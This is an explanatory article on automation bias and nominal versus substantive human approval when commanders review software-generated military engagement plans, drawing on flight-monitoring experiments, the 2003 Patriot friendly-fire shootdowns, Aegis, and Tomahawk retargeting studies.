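# Automation Bias and Nominal Approval When Commanders Review Machine-Generated Engagement Plans

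## What the commander approves and how machine advice distorts judgement

An engagement plan is a proposal that pairs targets with weapons or units and sets the time of each strike. Staff officers used to draft these plans by hand from intelligence reports, maps and spreadsheets, and a commander or a delegate approved them. Several armed forces now leave much of the drafting to decision-support systems, which propose or rank options but leave the decision to a person. Human approval protects people only if the approver can notice a bad plan and stop it, and research since the 1990s on pilots and other operators gives reason to doubt this. People who receive machine advice that is usually right tend to accept it without seeking or weighing the evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

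The best-known system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. By early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for it, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the research institute CSIS, estimates that it has roughly 80,000 users by extrapolating Palantir's own claims about growth. US forces have used the system in the war with Iran, and NATO tested its own version in an exercise that ended in May 2026, as Janes reported. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists other such systems, including Gospel and Lavender in Israel and Delta, GisArta and Kropyva in Ukraine. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover such software. *AI Decision Support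 Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) attributes this gap to a presumption that a system which only recommends leaves human judgement intact.

### From sensor data to an order

Suppose a headquarters receives a plan that pairs 40 targets with weapons. Thirty-nine pairings are sound, but pairing 17 sends an aircraft against a warehouse that an outdated target record lists as an ammunition store. The enemy emptied the building four months ago, and a furniture dealer now rents it. Outdated records are an ordinary problem. US air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides that different commands revise separately, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that a target one command has moved to the no-strike list can remain in another command's older copy of the target list.

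The plan begins with detection, in which computer-vision software searches satellite images and drone video and draws a yellow box around each possible target. In the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the whole staff receives the results in real time. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* names the field artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts among those who view them. They see a picture and a label, and can confirm or correct the label. Nothing is wrong with the warehouse at this point, since the building stands where the record puts it.

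Next, somebody nominates the target. Truthdig's opinion piece *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a Pentagon demonstration in which moving a detection into the targeting workflow takes three mouse clicks. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' illustrative case, analysts see a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians for each target. In the US air planning cycle, the nominations end up in a single prioritised list. Pairing 17 could most easily be dropped at this stage, because the analysts can still see the target record and its date.

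The next step is weapon pairing. According to CSIS, an algorithm in Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers available for a strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious about air strikes. They expect software to gather the facts about weapons, aircraft and crews, but doubt that it can reliably choose the weapon. Either way, the targeting officer who reviews this step has moved on from asking what the building is to asking what would destroy it.

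Scheduling then fits the 40 strikes together with escorts, tankers and crews, a problem similar to routing parcels. In the notional US cycle, which takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, the target list locks 36 hours before the first sortie. As the hours pass, the record gets older and doubts about a single target become harder to act on, because a late change to one mission can force changes throughout the schedule.

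The plan now goes to the commander for approval. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff makes this step a separate phase, "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment". The commander, usually with a legal adviser, sees 40 lines, each giving the target, weapon, time, confidence and expected harm to civilians. For pairing 17, the expected harm to civilians is the one figure that should raise an alarm, but it may be worthless because the software calculated it for an ammunition store, not a shop with customers in it.

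After approval the software turns the plan into orders, and the people who receive them are not well placed to question the targets. An air tasking order gives mission numbers, call signs, target locations and times in a rigid format meant for machines. For artillery, Maven passes the target and the fire order straight to the unit once a person has approved them. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that a Palantir representative described a further step to Rozouvan, in which the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile.

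A strike can be wrong even when every step after nomination is flawless. If the target is an empty warehouse, the weapon can still suit the building, the aircraft can arrive on time, and a reviewer who checks the plan for consistency will find no conflicts. Only evidence from outside the plan, such as last week's imagery, exposes the error. Smaller targeting cells also have fewer people who might remember that the warehouse is empty. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

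### The ten levels of automation

Headquarters differ in how much they let the software do before a person steps in. The usual measure is a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | In the 40-target plan |
|---|---|---|
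| 1 | Gives no help | Staff pair every target by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Staff choose from all weapons in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Staff choose from three weapons per target |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Staff receive one pairing per target and issue the orders themselves |
| 5 | Acts if approved | Orders go out when the commander approves |
| 6 | Acts unless vetoed within a set time | Orders go out at 18:00 unless the commander stops them |
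| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Staff receive notice after the orders have gone out |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Staff learn of the orders if they query the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Staff hear only of strikes that meet a preset rule |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person | Staff have no part |

Engagement plans of the kind described here sit at levels 4 and 5. In air defence, the US Army's Patriot missile system has an automatic mode at level 6, in which it fires at threats that meet set parameters while an operator can halt the engagement. It also has a semi-automatic mode, nearer to level 4, in which it ranks the threats and an operator fires. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes both modes.

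A single automation level rarely describes a whole plan, since different steps can run at different levels. If the detection software publishes its labels without human approval, that step runs at about level 7, and a commander who approves the plan at level 5 is approving whatever labels the software produced.

### Bias, complacency and aversion

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. The commander commits one by approving pairing 17 when recent pictures in the same system show furniture vans at the loading dock. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the detection software might fail to box a missile launcher that is plain to see in the drone video, and the staff, who have come to rely on the boxes, leave the launcher out of the plan.

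Commission and omission errors can be hard to tell apart. A reviewer who approves pairing 17 because the plan recommends it makes a commission error, while one who approves it because no warning appeared comes closer to an omission error. The distinction still helps in choosing remedies, because better warnings do not help a reviewer who ignores contrary evidence.

Complacency is checking less than the situation warrants. An analyst who opens the source imagery for the first 15 pairings, finds no flaws and passes the other 25 without checking them is complacent, even if none of those 25 is flawed.

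Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects machine advice that is right, or more reliable than their own judgement. A commander might strike out pairing 8, a correctly identified radar, because the software once labelled a crane as a radar, even though the staff's own identifications are wrong more often. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people, although its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite this as a real case of algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected the system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in their 2024 study that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If so, "aversion" fits poorly, because the crew could not have rejected information they had not taken in. Both accounts describe the crew as under extreme stress.

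### The flight-monitoring experiment

Much of what people say about the size of automation bias goes back to one experiment. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a full account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, a continuous task that took most of their attention. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It worked properly for 88 events, stayed silent for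 six, and for the other six gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. When asked afterwards, everyone in the group remembered that the instruments were accurate.

Of the six events on which the aid was silent, the aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) and the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave wrong directives, the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. The 65% has no comparison figure because the unaided students had no directives to follow. Mary Cummings, an engineer who later applied this research to missile retargeting, gives the same three percentages, as does Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

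The abstract of the 1999 paper states that the unaided participants outperformed the aided ones, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The averages in Skitka's report show that the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The aid therefore helped overall if every error counted the same. If an error on one of those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without it. Bombing a furniture shop is well over 1.8 times as bad as overlooking a routine item in a plan, so a system can improve a staff's average performance and still make the staff's worst mistakes more likely.

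Students taking part in experiments for course credit differ greatly from a commander and a legal adviser, but professionals have not done obviously better. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other indicators of fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway, though they later stated in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Soldiers may differ from both groups, since Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin found that West Point cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public.

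### Why reviewers stop checking

Checking a pairing takes much more effort than accepting it, and "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort," as Skitka and colleagues write in a line quoted by Aviation Today. To verify pairing 17, a reviewer has to find the target record, look at its date, call up newer imagery and compare the two. Approving it takes a click. The students in the experiment could check far more easily, because the contradicting gauge was on the same screen as the wrong directive, but they still followed the directive about two times in three. Some of them seem to have left the checking to the aid. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

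Effort is only part of the explanation, because reviewers also have other work. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the one the machine seems to be handling to those that only they can do. As long as the machine works, this does no harm, and the habit grows stronger. Inattention would also explain why people sometimes look straight at contradictory information and fail to take it in. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, telling a busy commander to be careful will achieve little while the radio, the briefing and the next plan compete for the same attention.

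A good record makes automation bias worse. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The aid in the flight experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, whereas the plan in the example has one flaw in 40 pairings. A reviewer who has approved five such plans without incident has seen 200 pairings with no flaw that anyone on the staff knows of. It is reasonable for the reviewer to trust the average pairing, but that trust doesn't help to find the flawed one. Bias doesn't require a high opinion of the machine either. The students in the flight experiment guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94% for both announcements and directives, yet they still followed its wrong directives.

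The reviewer often cannot see how the software reached its recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect over-trust to be worst where a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation, because the reviewer then has no intermediate result to test. A confidence figure is a poor substitute, since image classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that officers trained to double-check everything may stop doing so because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". For pairing 17, the system might well have cross-checked the target list, but against the same outdated record.

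### Nominal approval and substantive review

In 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook two coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of the Patriot errors of that war, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had misidentified. A researcher whom Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote described the operators as "nominally in control". These engagements included a human decision according to the ten-level scale, but in effect they had none.

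Approval is nominal when it involves no check that could have changed the outcome, while a substantive review has a good chance of finding and changing a flawed plan. The approver's rank and the length of the meeting don't determine which has taken place. A commander who spends an hour on a briefing that only redisplays the software's output gives nominal approval. A captain who sorts the 40 targets by the date of their records and phones to ask about the oldest has substantively reviewed the risk of outdated records in ten minutes.

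Two rates measure the difference. The miss rate is the share of flawed plans, or flawed single pairings, that a reviewer approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound ones that a reviewer rejects. If one of the 40 pairings is flawed, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right about 39 of them, or 97.5%, but has a miss rate of 100%. Rejecting all 40 would reduce the miss rate to zero but would be useless, because it would also reject every sound pairing. When nearly all of the software's advice is good, careful and careless commanders agree with it almost equally often, so how often they agree reveals very little about the quality of their review.

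How far a reviewer can reduce the miss rate depends on the time and effort needed to check the machine's output against evidence. At five minutes a pairing, checking the full plan takes three hours and twenty minutes. Checking ten pairings at random takes fifty minutes and has a one-in-four chance of including the warehouse. In war, people often discover a plan's flaws late or never, so an auditor who wants to measure a headquarters' miss rate has to put known flaws, called seeded errors, into an exercise plan and count how many the reviewers catch.

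## Approving item by item or as a whole, by consent or by veto

Whoever sets up a review of engagement plans has to decide how much a single approval covers and what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Both choices affect how many bad strikes get through, however good the reviewer is.

### One approval for 40 pairings

Suppose the software gets each pairing right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 40 pairings in a 40-target plan are right is 0.99 to the power 40, or about 0.67, so about one plan in three contains at least one error. With 100 pairings, about 63% of plans would contain one. For 95% of 40-target plans to be free of errors, the software would have to get each pairing right 99.87% of the time.

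Real errors are rarely independent. One outdated target list can spoil several pairings at once, which bunches the errors in fewer plans but leaves the average at 0.4 bad pairings per plan. Bunching helps a reviewer who finds one error, because the reviewer then knows to check the other pairings that rely on the same list.

A single yes or no on the whole plan also makes doubts harder to act on, because a commander who suspects pairing 17 is wrong has to hold up 39 other strikes to stop it. If each pairing has its own approval, the commander can remove the warehouse and approve the rest, although the schedulers may then have to reassign the aircraft.

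The table compares three arrangements, assuming that a proper check takes five minutes and that reading through a list takes ten.

| What one approval covers | Time for 40 pairings | Does the reviewer open the record for pairing 17? |
|---|---|---|
| Each pairing | 200 minutes | Yes |
| The ten riskiest pairings singly, the other 30 as a block | 60 minutes | Only if the sorting puts it in the top ten |
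| The whole plan | 10 minutes | No |

Sorting by risk is much better than checking ten pairings at random, but only if the sorting doesn't depend on the error. If the staff sort by expected harm to civilians, the warehouse is ranked among the safe pairings, because the software calculated the harm for an ammunition store. Sorting by the software's confidence could go wrong in the same way. The age of the target record is a better guide, since it doesn't depend on what the software takes the building to be. Checking two of the other 30 pairings at random would add ten minutes and, over many plans, show whether flawed pairings are ending up in the block.

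Approving each pairing separately does little by itself to ensure careful review, since a reviewer can click 40 times in two minutes. It can also hide faults that appear only when pairings are considered together. Two strikes may hit the same building, or the expected harm to civilians may be tolerable for each strike but not for six strikes on one neighbourhood. The reviewer therefore still needs to examine the whole plan after the separate checks.

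### If the reviewer does nothing

Level 5 on the ten-level scale is review by consent and level 6 is review by veto. Aviation researchers call them management by consent and management by exception. If the commander leaves the room at 17:50 to take a call, a plan that needs consent waits, while a plan subject to veto goes out at 18:00. Review by veto also leaves a poorer record, because when nobody objects, the log doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the plan and agreed or was away on a call.

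*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, most commonly for reasons of control. The pilots leaned towards veto when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. However, busy reviewers are also the least likely to notice what needs vetoing.

A veto also forces the reviewer to judge when to step in. A reviewer who steps in early may have little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for more may leave no time to act. Dekker and Woods call this choice a dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They ran an experiment with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions.

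Consent has its own weaknesses, which Olson and Sarter (2001) studied in the cockpit in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction combined incompatible goals or because the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately. The researchers also examined the effects of time pressure and display design.

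The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were particularly bad at noticing conflicts in how the automation carried out the instruction, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the difficulty of predicting what it would do next. Because all the pilots worked under consent, the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with a veto.

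The same trouble could arise with an engagement plan. A commander approves a strike on a warehouse, and the software also moves a tanker and cancels another sortie to make the timing work. A commander thinking about the warehouse has no reason to expect either change. The approval screen should therefore list everything the approval will trigger.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

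The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. Because about 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, the board estimated that there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, the same arithmetic as for the 40-target plan gives a 63% chance of at least one mistake in a million observations.

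On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened. Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by their flight path, using criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile symbol coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

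The ministry does not name the engagement mode, and the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's general operating protocol as "largely automatic". But a crew that has a minute to decide and then launches is, in effect, working by consent. This crew had very little evidence with which to question the computer. Patriot's control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An IFF reply would have cleared the Tornado, but the computer had already used the missing reply as one of its criteria, so the crew learned nothing new from it.

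Better evidence existed, but the crew couldn't easily get it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, concludes that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

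The British board of inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the flight path was changing. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules of engagement.

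After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how they arranged this. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In effect, this added a consent step to a veto mode.

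On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. The director had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile with its seeker, found the F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

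The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on a summary from Central Command. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery did the same, and the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts are compatible if the launch order in the summary was the order to ready the launchers, which had the same effect. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley regards the recommendation as hindsight bias, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

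The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had the most trouble when the automation did more than they expected. It also did more than the tactical director expected, with far worse results. A consent step needs a control with only one meaning, because if "ready" can also mean "fire", a commander may give consent without knowing it.

Military reviewers responded by asking for more human control. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended running the system manually and acknowledged that Patriot had positively identified too few aircraft in earlier exercises. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator oversight and changes to the software, displays and training. Manual operation alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down seems to have made the decision itself. The crew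 needed another source of evidence or a reason to wait.

### How the Navy uses Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, offers nearly the same choices as Patriot. Kahn and colleagues match the two systems' modes in their 2024 comparison, where "doctrine" means a set of rules that the crew switches on.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
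| The computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrines |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires (consent) | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it (veto) | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |

An Aegis crew can choose which tasks to automate in a given situation. For example, it can have the computer send IFF challenges to every aircraft in one area while people still identify the tracks and decide whether to fire. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it has begun.

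The two services also had different habits. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply. A visual check might have saved the Tornado. But the manual told crews to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short.

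The Navy's preference for human judgement has not prevented serious mistakes, of which the Vincennes was the worst. In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18F. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship's screens had shown US jets as "unknown" and that the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Navy later spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators also found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The software had failed to identify the jets but had not labelled them as hostile, and the crew guessed wrong, so this doesn't look like a commission error.

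### When a veto makes sense

The case for a veto is strongest against a fast missile attack. Hawley, a critic of Patriot, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many ballistic missiles arrive at once, because people could not approve each shot in time. The engineers who built Patriot's automatic mode adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was much less likely than in the crowded airspace over Iraq.

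Requiring consent from higher up the chain of command can make a defence useless. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley writes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get that approval. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm.

The Patriot record suggests the default should depend on the type of threat. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) lists 11 engagements by US units in 2003. Ten were against tracks the system had classed as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were real missiles. The other, against a supposed anti-radiation missile, destroyed the Tornado.

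This comparison assumes that there is no time to check a ballistic track and that the interceptor always hits its target. With nine real missiles for every friendly aircraft, firing by default does less harm than holding fire if a missile that gets through does more than one-ninth as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile aimed at a crowded base would easily do that much. Ten engagements are too few to establish the ratio, but they give some support to approval by veto for ballistic tracks. The Tornado case doesn't support it for anti-radiation missiles, because the crew had a minute and waiting would probably have corrected the computer's mistake.

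Switching on a veto mode amounts to approving a block of engagements that nobody has seen yet, so the criteria for firing need review beforehand. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, argues that policy should define human judgement throughout the engagement process instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. In the Tornado case, the most useful review might have taken place before the war, when somebody could have narrowed the missile criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

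*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds might prevent an accidental click, but it isn't enough time to open a target record. The crew that mistakenly shot down the Tornado had a minute.

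Most planned strikes are not urgent enough to justify letting them proceed unless someone vetoes them. A warehouse will still be there in an hour, and the worst result of waiting is usually a wasted sortie or a rearranged schedule. A mobile launcher about to fire is closer to the case of missile defense, but a headquarters can still require someone to approve that weapon-target pairing separately, with a short deadline.

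## Ranked recommendation or filtered list: the Tomahawk retargeting experiments

When a mobile launcher appears during a strike, software can help the person choosing a weapon by removing the ones that can't do the job. It can also rank the remaining weapons and mark one as best. A filtered list is level 3 on the ten-level scale, and a list that marks one weapon as best is level 4. Ranking saves time, but a wrong ranking can mislead someone who would otherwise have chosen correctly.

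The US Navy faced this choice in the early 2000s while designing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, unlike earlier Tomahawks, a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected to fire as many as 128 missiles in a single strike and wanted some of them to circle overhead until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that reveals its position only when it starts transmitting. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested both kinds of list before a full prototype of the controller's screen existed.

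### One retargeting decision

Suppose a controller has charge of 12 missiles in flight when an enemy launcher switches on its radar at 12:10. The launcher will probably move at 12:25, so a missile has to reach it within 15 minutes. The computer eliminates nine missiles. Four lack the fuel, three would arrive too late, and two carry cluster warheads, which the rules of engagement forbid so close to a town. Three remain:

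| Missile | Present task | Flight time to launcher | Time left to decide | Computer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circling, no target | 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 |
| B | Weapons depot, low priority | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 |
| C | Command post, high priority | 11 minutes | 4 minutes | −6 |

A missile scores one point for each minute left to decide, and loses four points if redirecting it would mean abandoning a low-priority target or ten if the target is high-priority. Missile A scores highest by a wide margin. But a message at the edge of the same screen, sent at 12:02, contains an instruction to keep missile A for a second launcher that intelligence expects further north before 12:40. That instruction, which the formula doesn't take into account, makes missile B the right choice. A controller who sends missile A destroys the first launcher but has no missile left when the second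 appears at 12:30, because B and C have already hit their own targets.

Missile A would look attractive even without the scores, since it is the closest and has no target to give up. Removing the ranking doesn't show the controller the message, but it may make the controller compare what each of the three choices would give up, and someone doing that is more likely to remember that missile A is reserved.

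Cummings and Guerlain arrived at a similar worry by drawing a decision ladder, a type of diagram Rasmussen introduced in 1976 that shows the steps in a decision and what the decision-maker knows after each one. For retargeting, the steps run from noticing the new target, through finding and weighing candidate missiles, to sending the order. A controller who accepts a recommendation skips some of these steps and misses what they would have learned from them. Their examples include an intelligence forecast of another target, which a formula generally cannot take into account, and a missile whose communications are failing.

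They thought filtering was much safer to automate because it applies fixed rules about things like fuel and warheads. They believed it could run at level 7 without the controller losing any knowledge needed later. But filtering is only safe if the data are right. On their display, a missile that couldn't reach a target had an empty cell in that target's column. An outdated fuel reading would produce the same empty cell, and the controller would have no obvious reason to question it. Passing over a usable missile for that reason would be an omission error.

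### The test on paper

The experiment used printed sheets. Cummings and Guerlain recruited 70 undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces and trained them for about an hour and a half, with six practice sessions. Six failed a quiz on reading the display, which left 64.

Each sheet showed a grid with a row for every missile and a column for every target. The letter D marked a missile's current target, and a number in parentheses showed how much time remained to redirect it to another. The ranked version added a circle beside each candidate for the new target, ranging from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The formula behind the circles used the time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could keep circling. Cummings and Guerlain call the two versions levels 1 and 2 because they count only the computer's help with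 the final choice. If the filtering is counted too, the versions are at levels 3 and 4.

Every student made two decisions about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without, and the experimenters varied the order. They described a scenario aloud and projected a map of the missiles and targets. The student then marked an answer on the sheet while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the ranked trial included intelligence that the formula couldn't use and that made its top choice wrong.

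The students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001). They took no significantly more or less time when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. This is worrying because a student who noticed that the intelligence contradicted the black circle would presumably have needed time to resolve the conflict.

The ranking did not make the students significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.222). In the ranked trials, those who received a correct recommendation generally chose the right missile, and those who received a wrong one made more mistakes (p = 0.024). The paper gives the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart without exact figures, so readers can tell the direction of the effect but not the precise error rate.

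The accuracy results are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. The overall comparison combines trials in which the ranking was right with trials in which it was wrong, so a benefit and a harm could have cancelled out. In the comparison between right and wrong recommendations, students with a wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to take into account, which could have made their task harder even without any circles. Giving other students the same intelligence and a plain list would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

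Cummings and Guerlain also made an odd choice of statistical test. McNemar's test is meant for paired answers, usually from the same people, but each student saw only one ranked sheet, with either a right or a wrong recommendation. They acknowledge that the test doesn't establish cause and effect, and write that the results "suggest that the aid induces a bias".

### Why the designers dropped the ranking

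For the next prototype, a detailed computer simulation, Cummings and Guerlain kept the automatic filter but left out the ranking as a precaution. The ranking had made people faster without making them reliably more accurate, and a wrong choice could misdirect a million-dollar missile. The designers also couldn't ask experienced controllers how they used such a list, because the job didn't exist yet. They planned to reconsider the ranking after watching people use the simulation.

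In a later article, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues more generally that efficiency should not necessarily be a designer's main concern, because a highly efficient system can still produce bad decisions. Less automation means more work for the operators but keeps them engaged in the decision. This plausibly explains why a plain list might help, but the paper experiment didn't test it, since it measured only the students' speed and answers.

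A paper prototype is a cheap way to test whether people can read a display and whether a mark beside one option changes what they choose. Cummings and Guerlain defend the method by citing research in which paper and computer prototypes gave similar results in usability tests. But that research concerned websites, and finding a confusing button is a different problem from measuring how far people trust advice about weapons.

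The test was on paper, so no clock ran down and no missile moved. The students also had no other missiles to watch while they decided. Perhaps the biggest limitation is that each student made only one decision with a ranked list after the practice sessions. A controller who has seen 200 good rankings might check the next one less carefully, as people tend to do with consistently accurate aids, but might also have learned which kinds of instruction the ranking doesn't account for. A test with two trials can't show which effect would be stronger.

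### Planning against the clock

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, including Cummings, tested whether people rely on the computer more when they are short of time. The 16 participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles on several ships with a set of planned missions.

Each mission needed a missile with the right navigation equipment and warhead. There were too few missiles for all the missions, so participants had to cover the high-priority missions first. They were also supposed to prefer missiles with a good chance of hitting and ships due back in port soon. They could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan always met the equipment and warhead requirements but was usually not the best possible, and the experimenters told the participants this.

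Every participant did the task twice with slightly different scenarios. In one run the orders stayed the same. In the other, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the mission priorities, leaving participants 90 seconds to revise the plan.

Participants asked the computer for help more often in the run with new orders, with twice the odds of more frequent use (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Doubling the odds would, for example, turn an even chance of asking for help into a two-in-three chance. The quality of the final plans did not differ significantly between the two runs.

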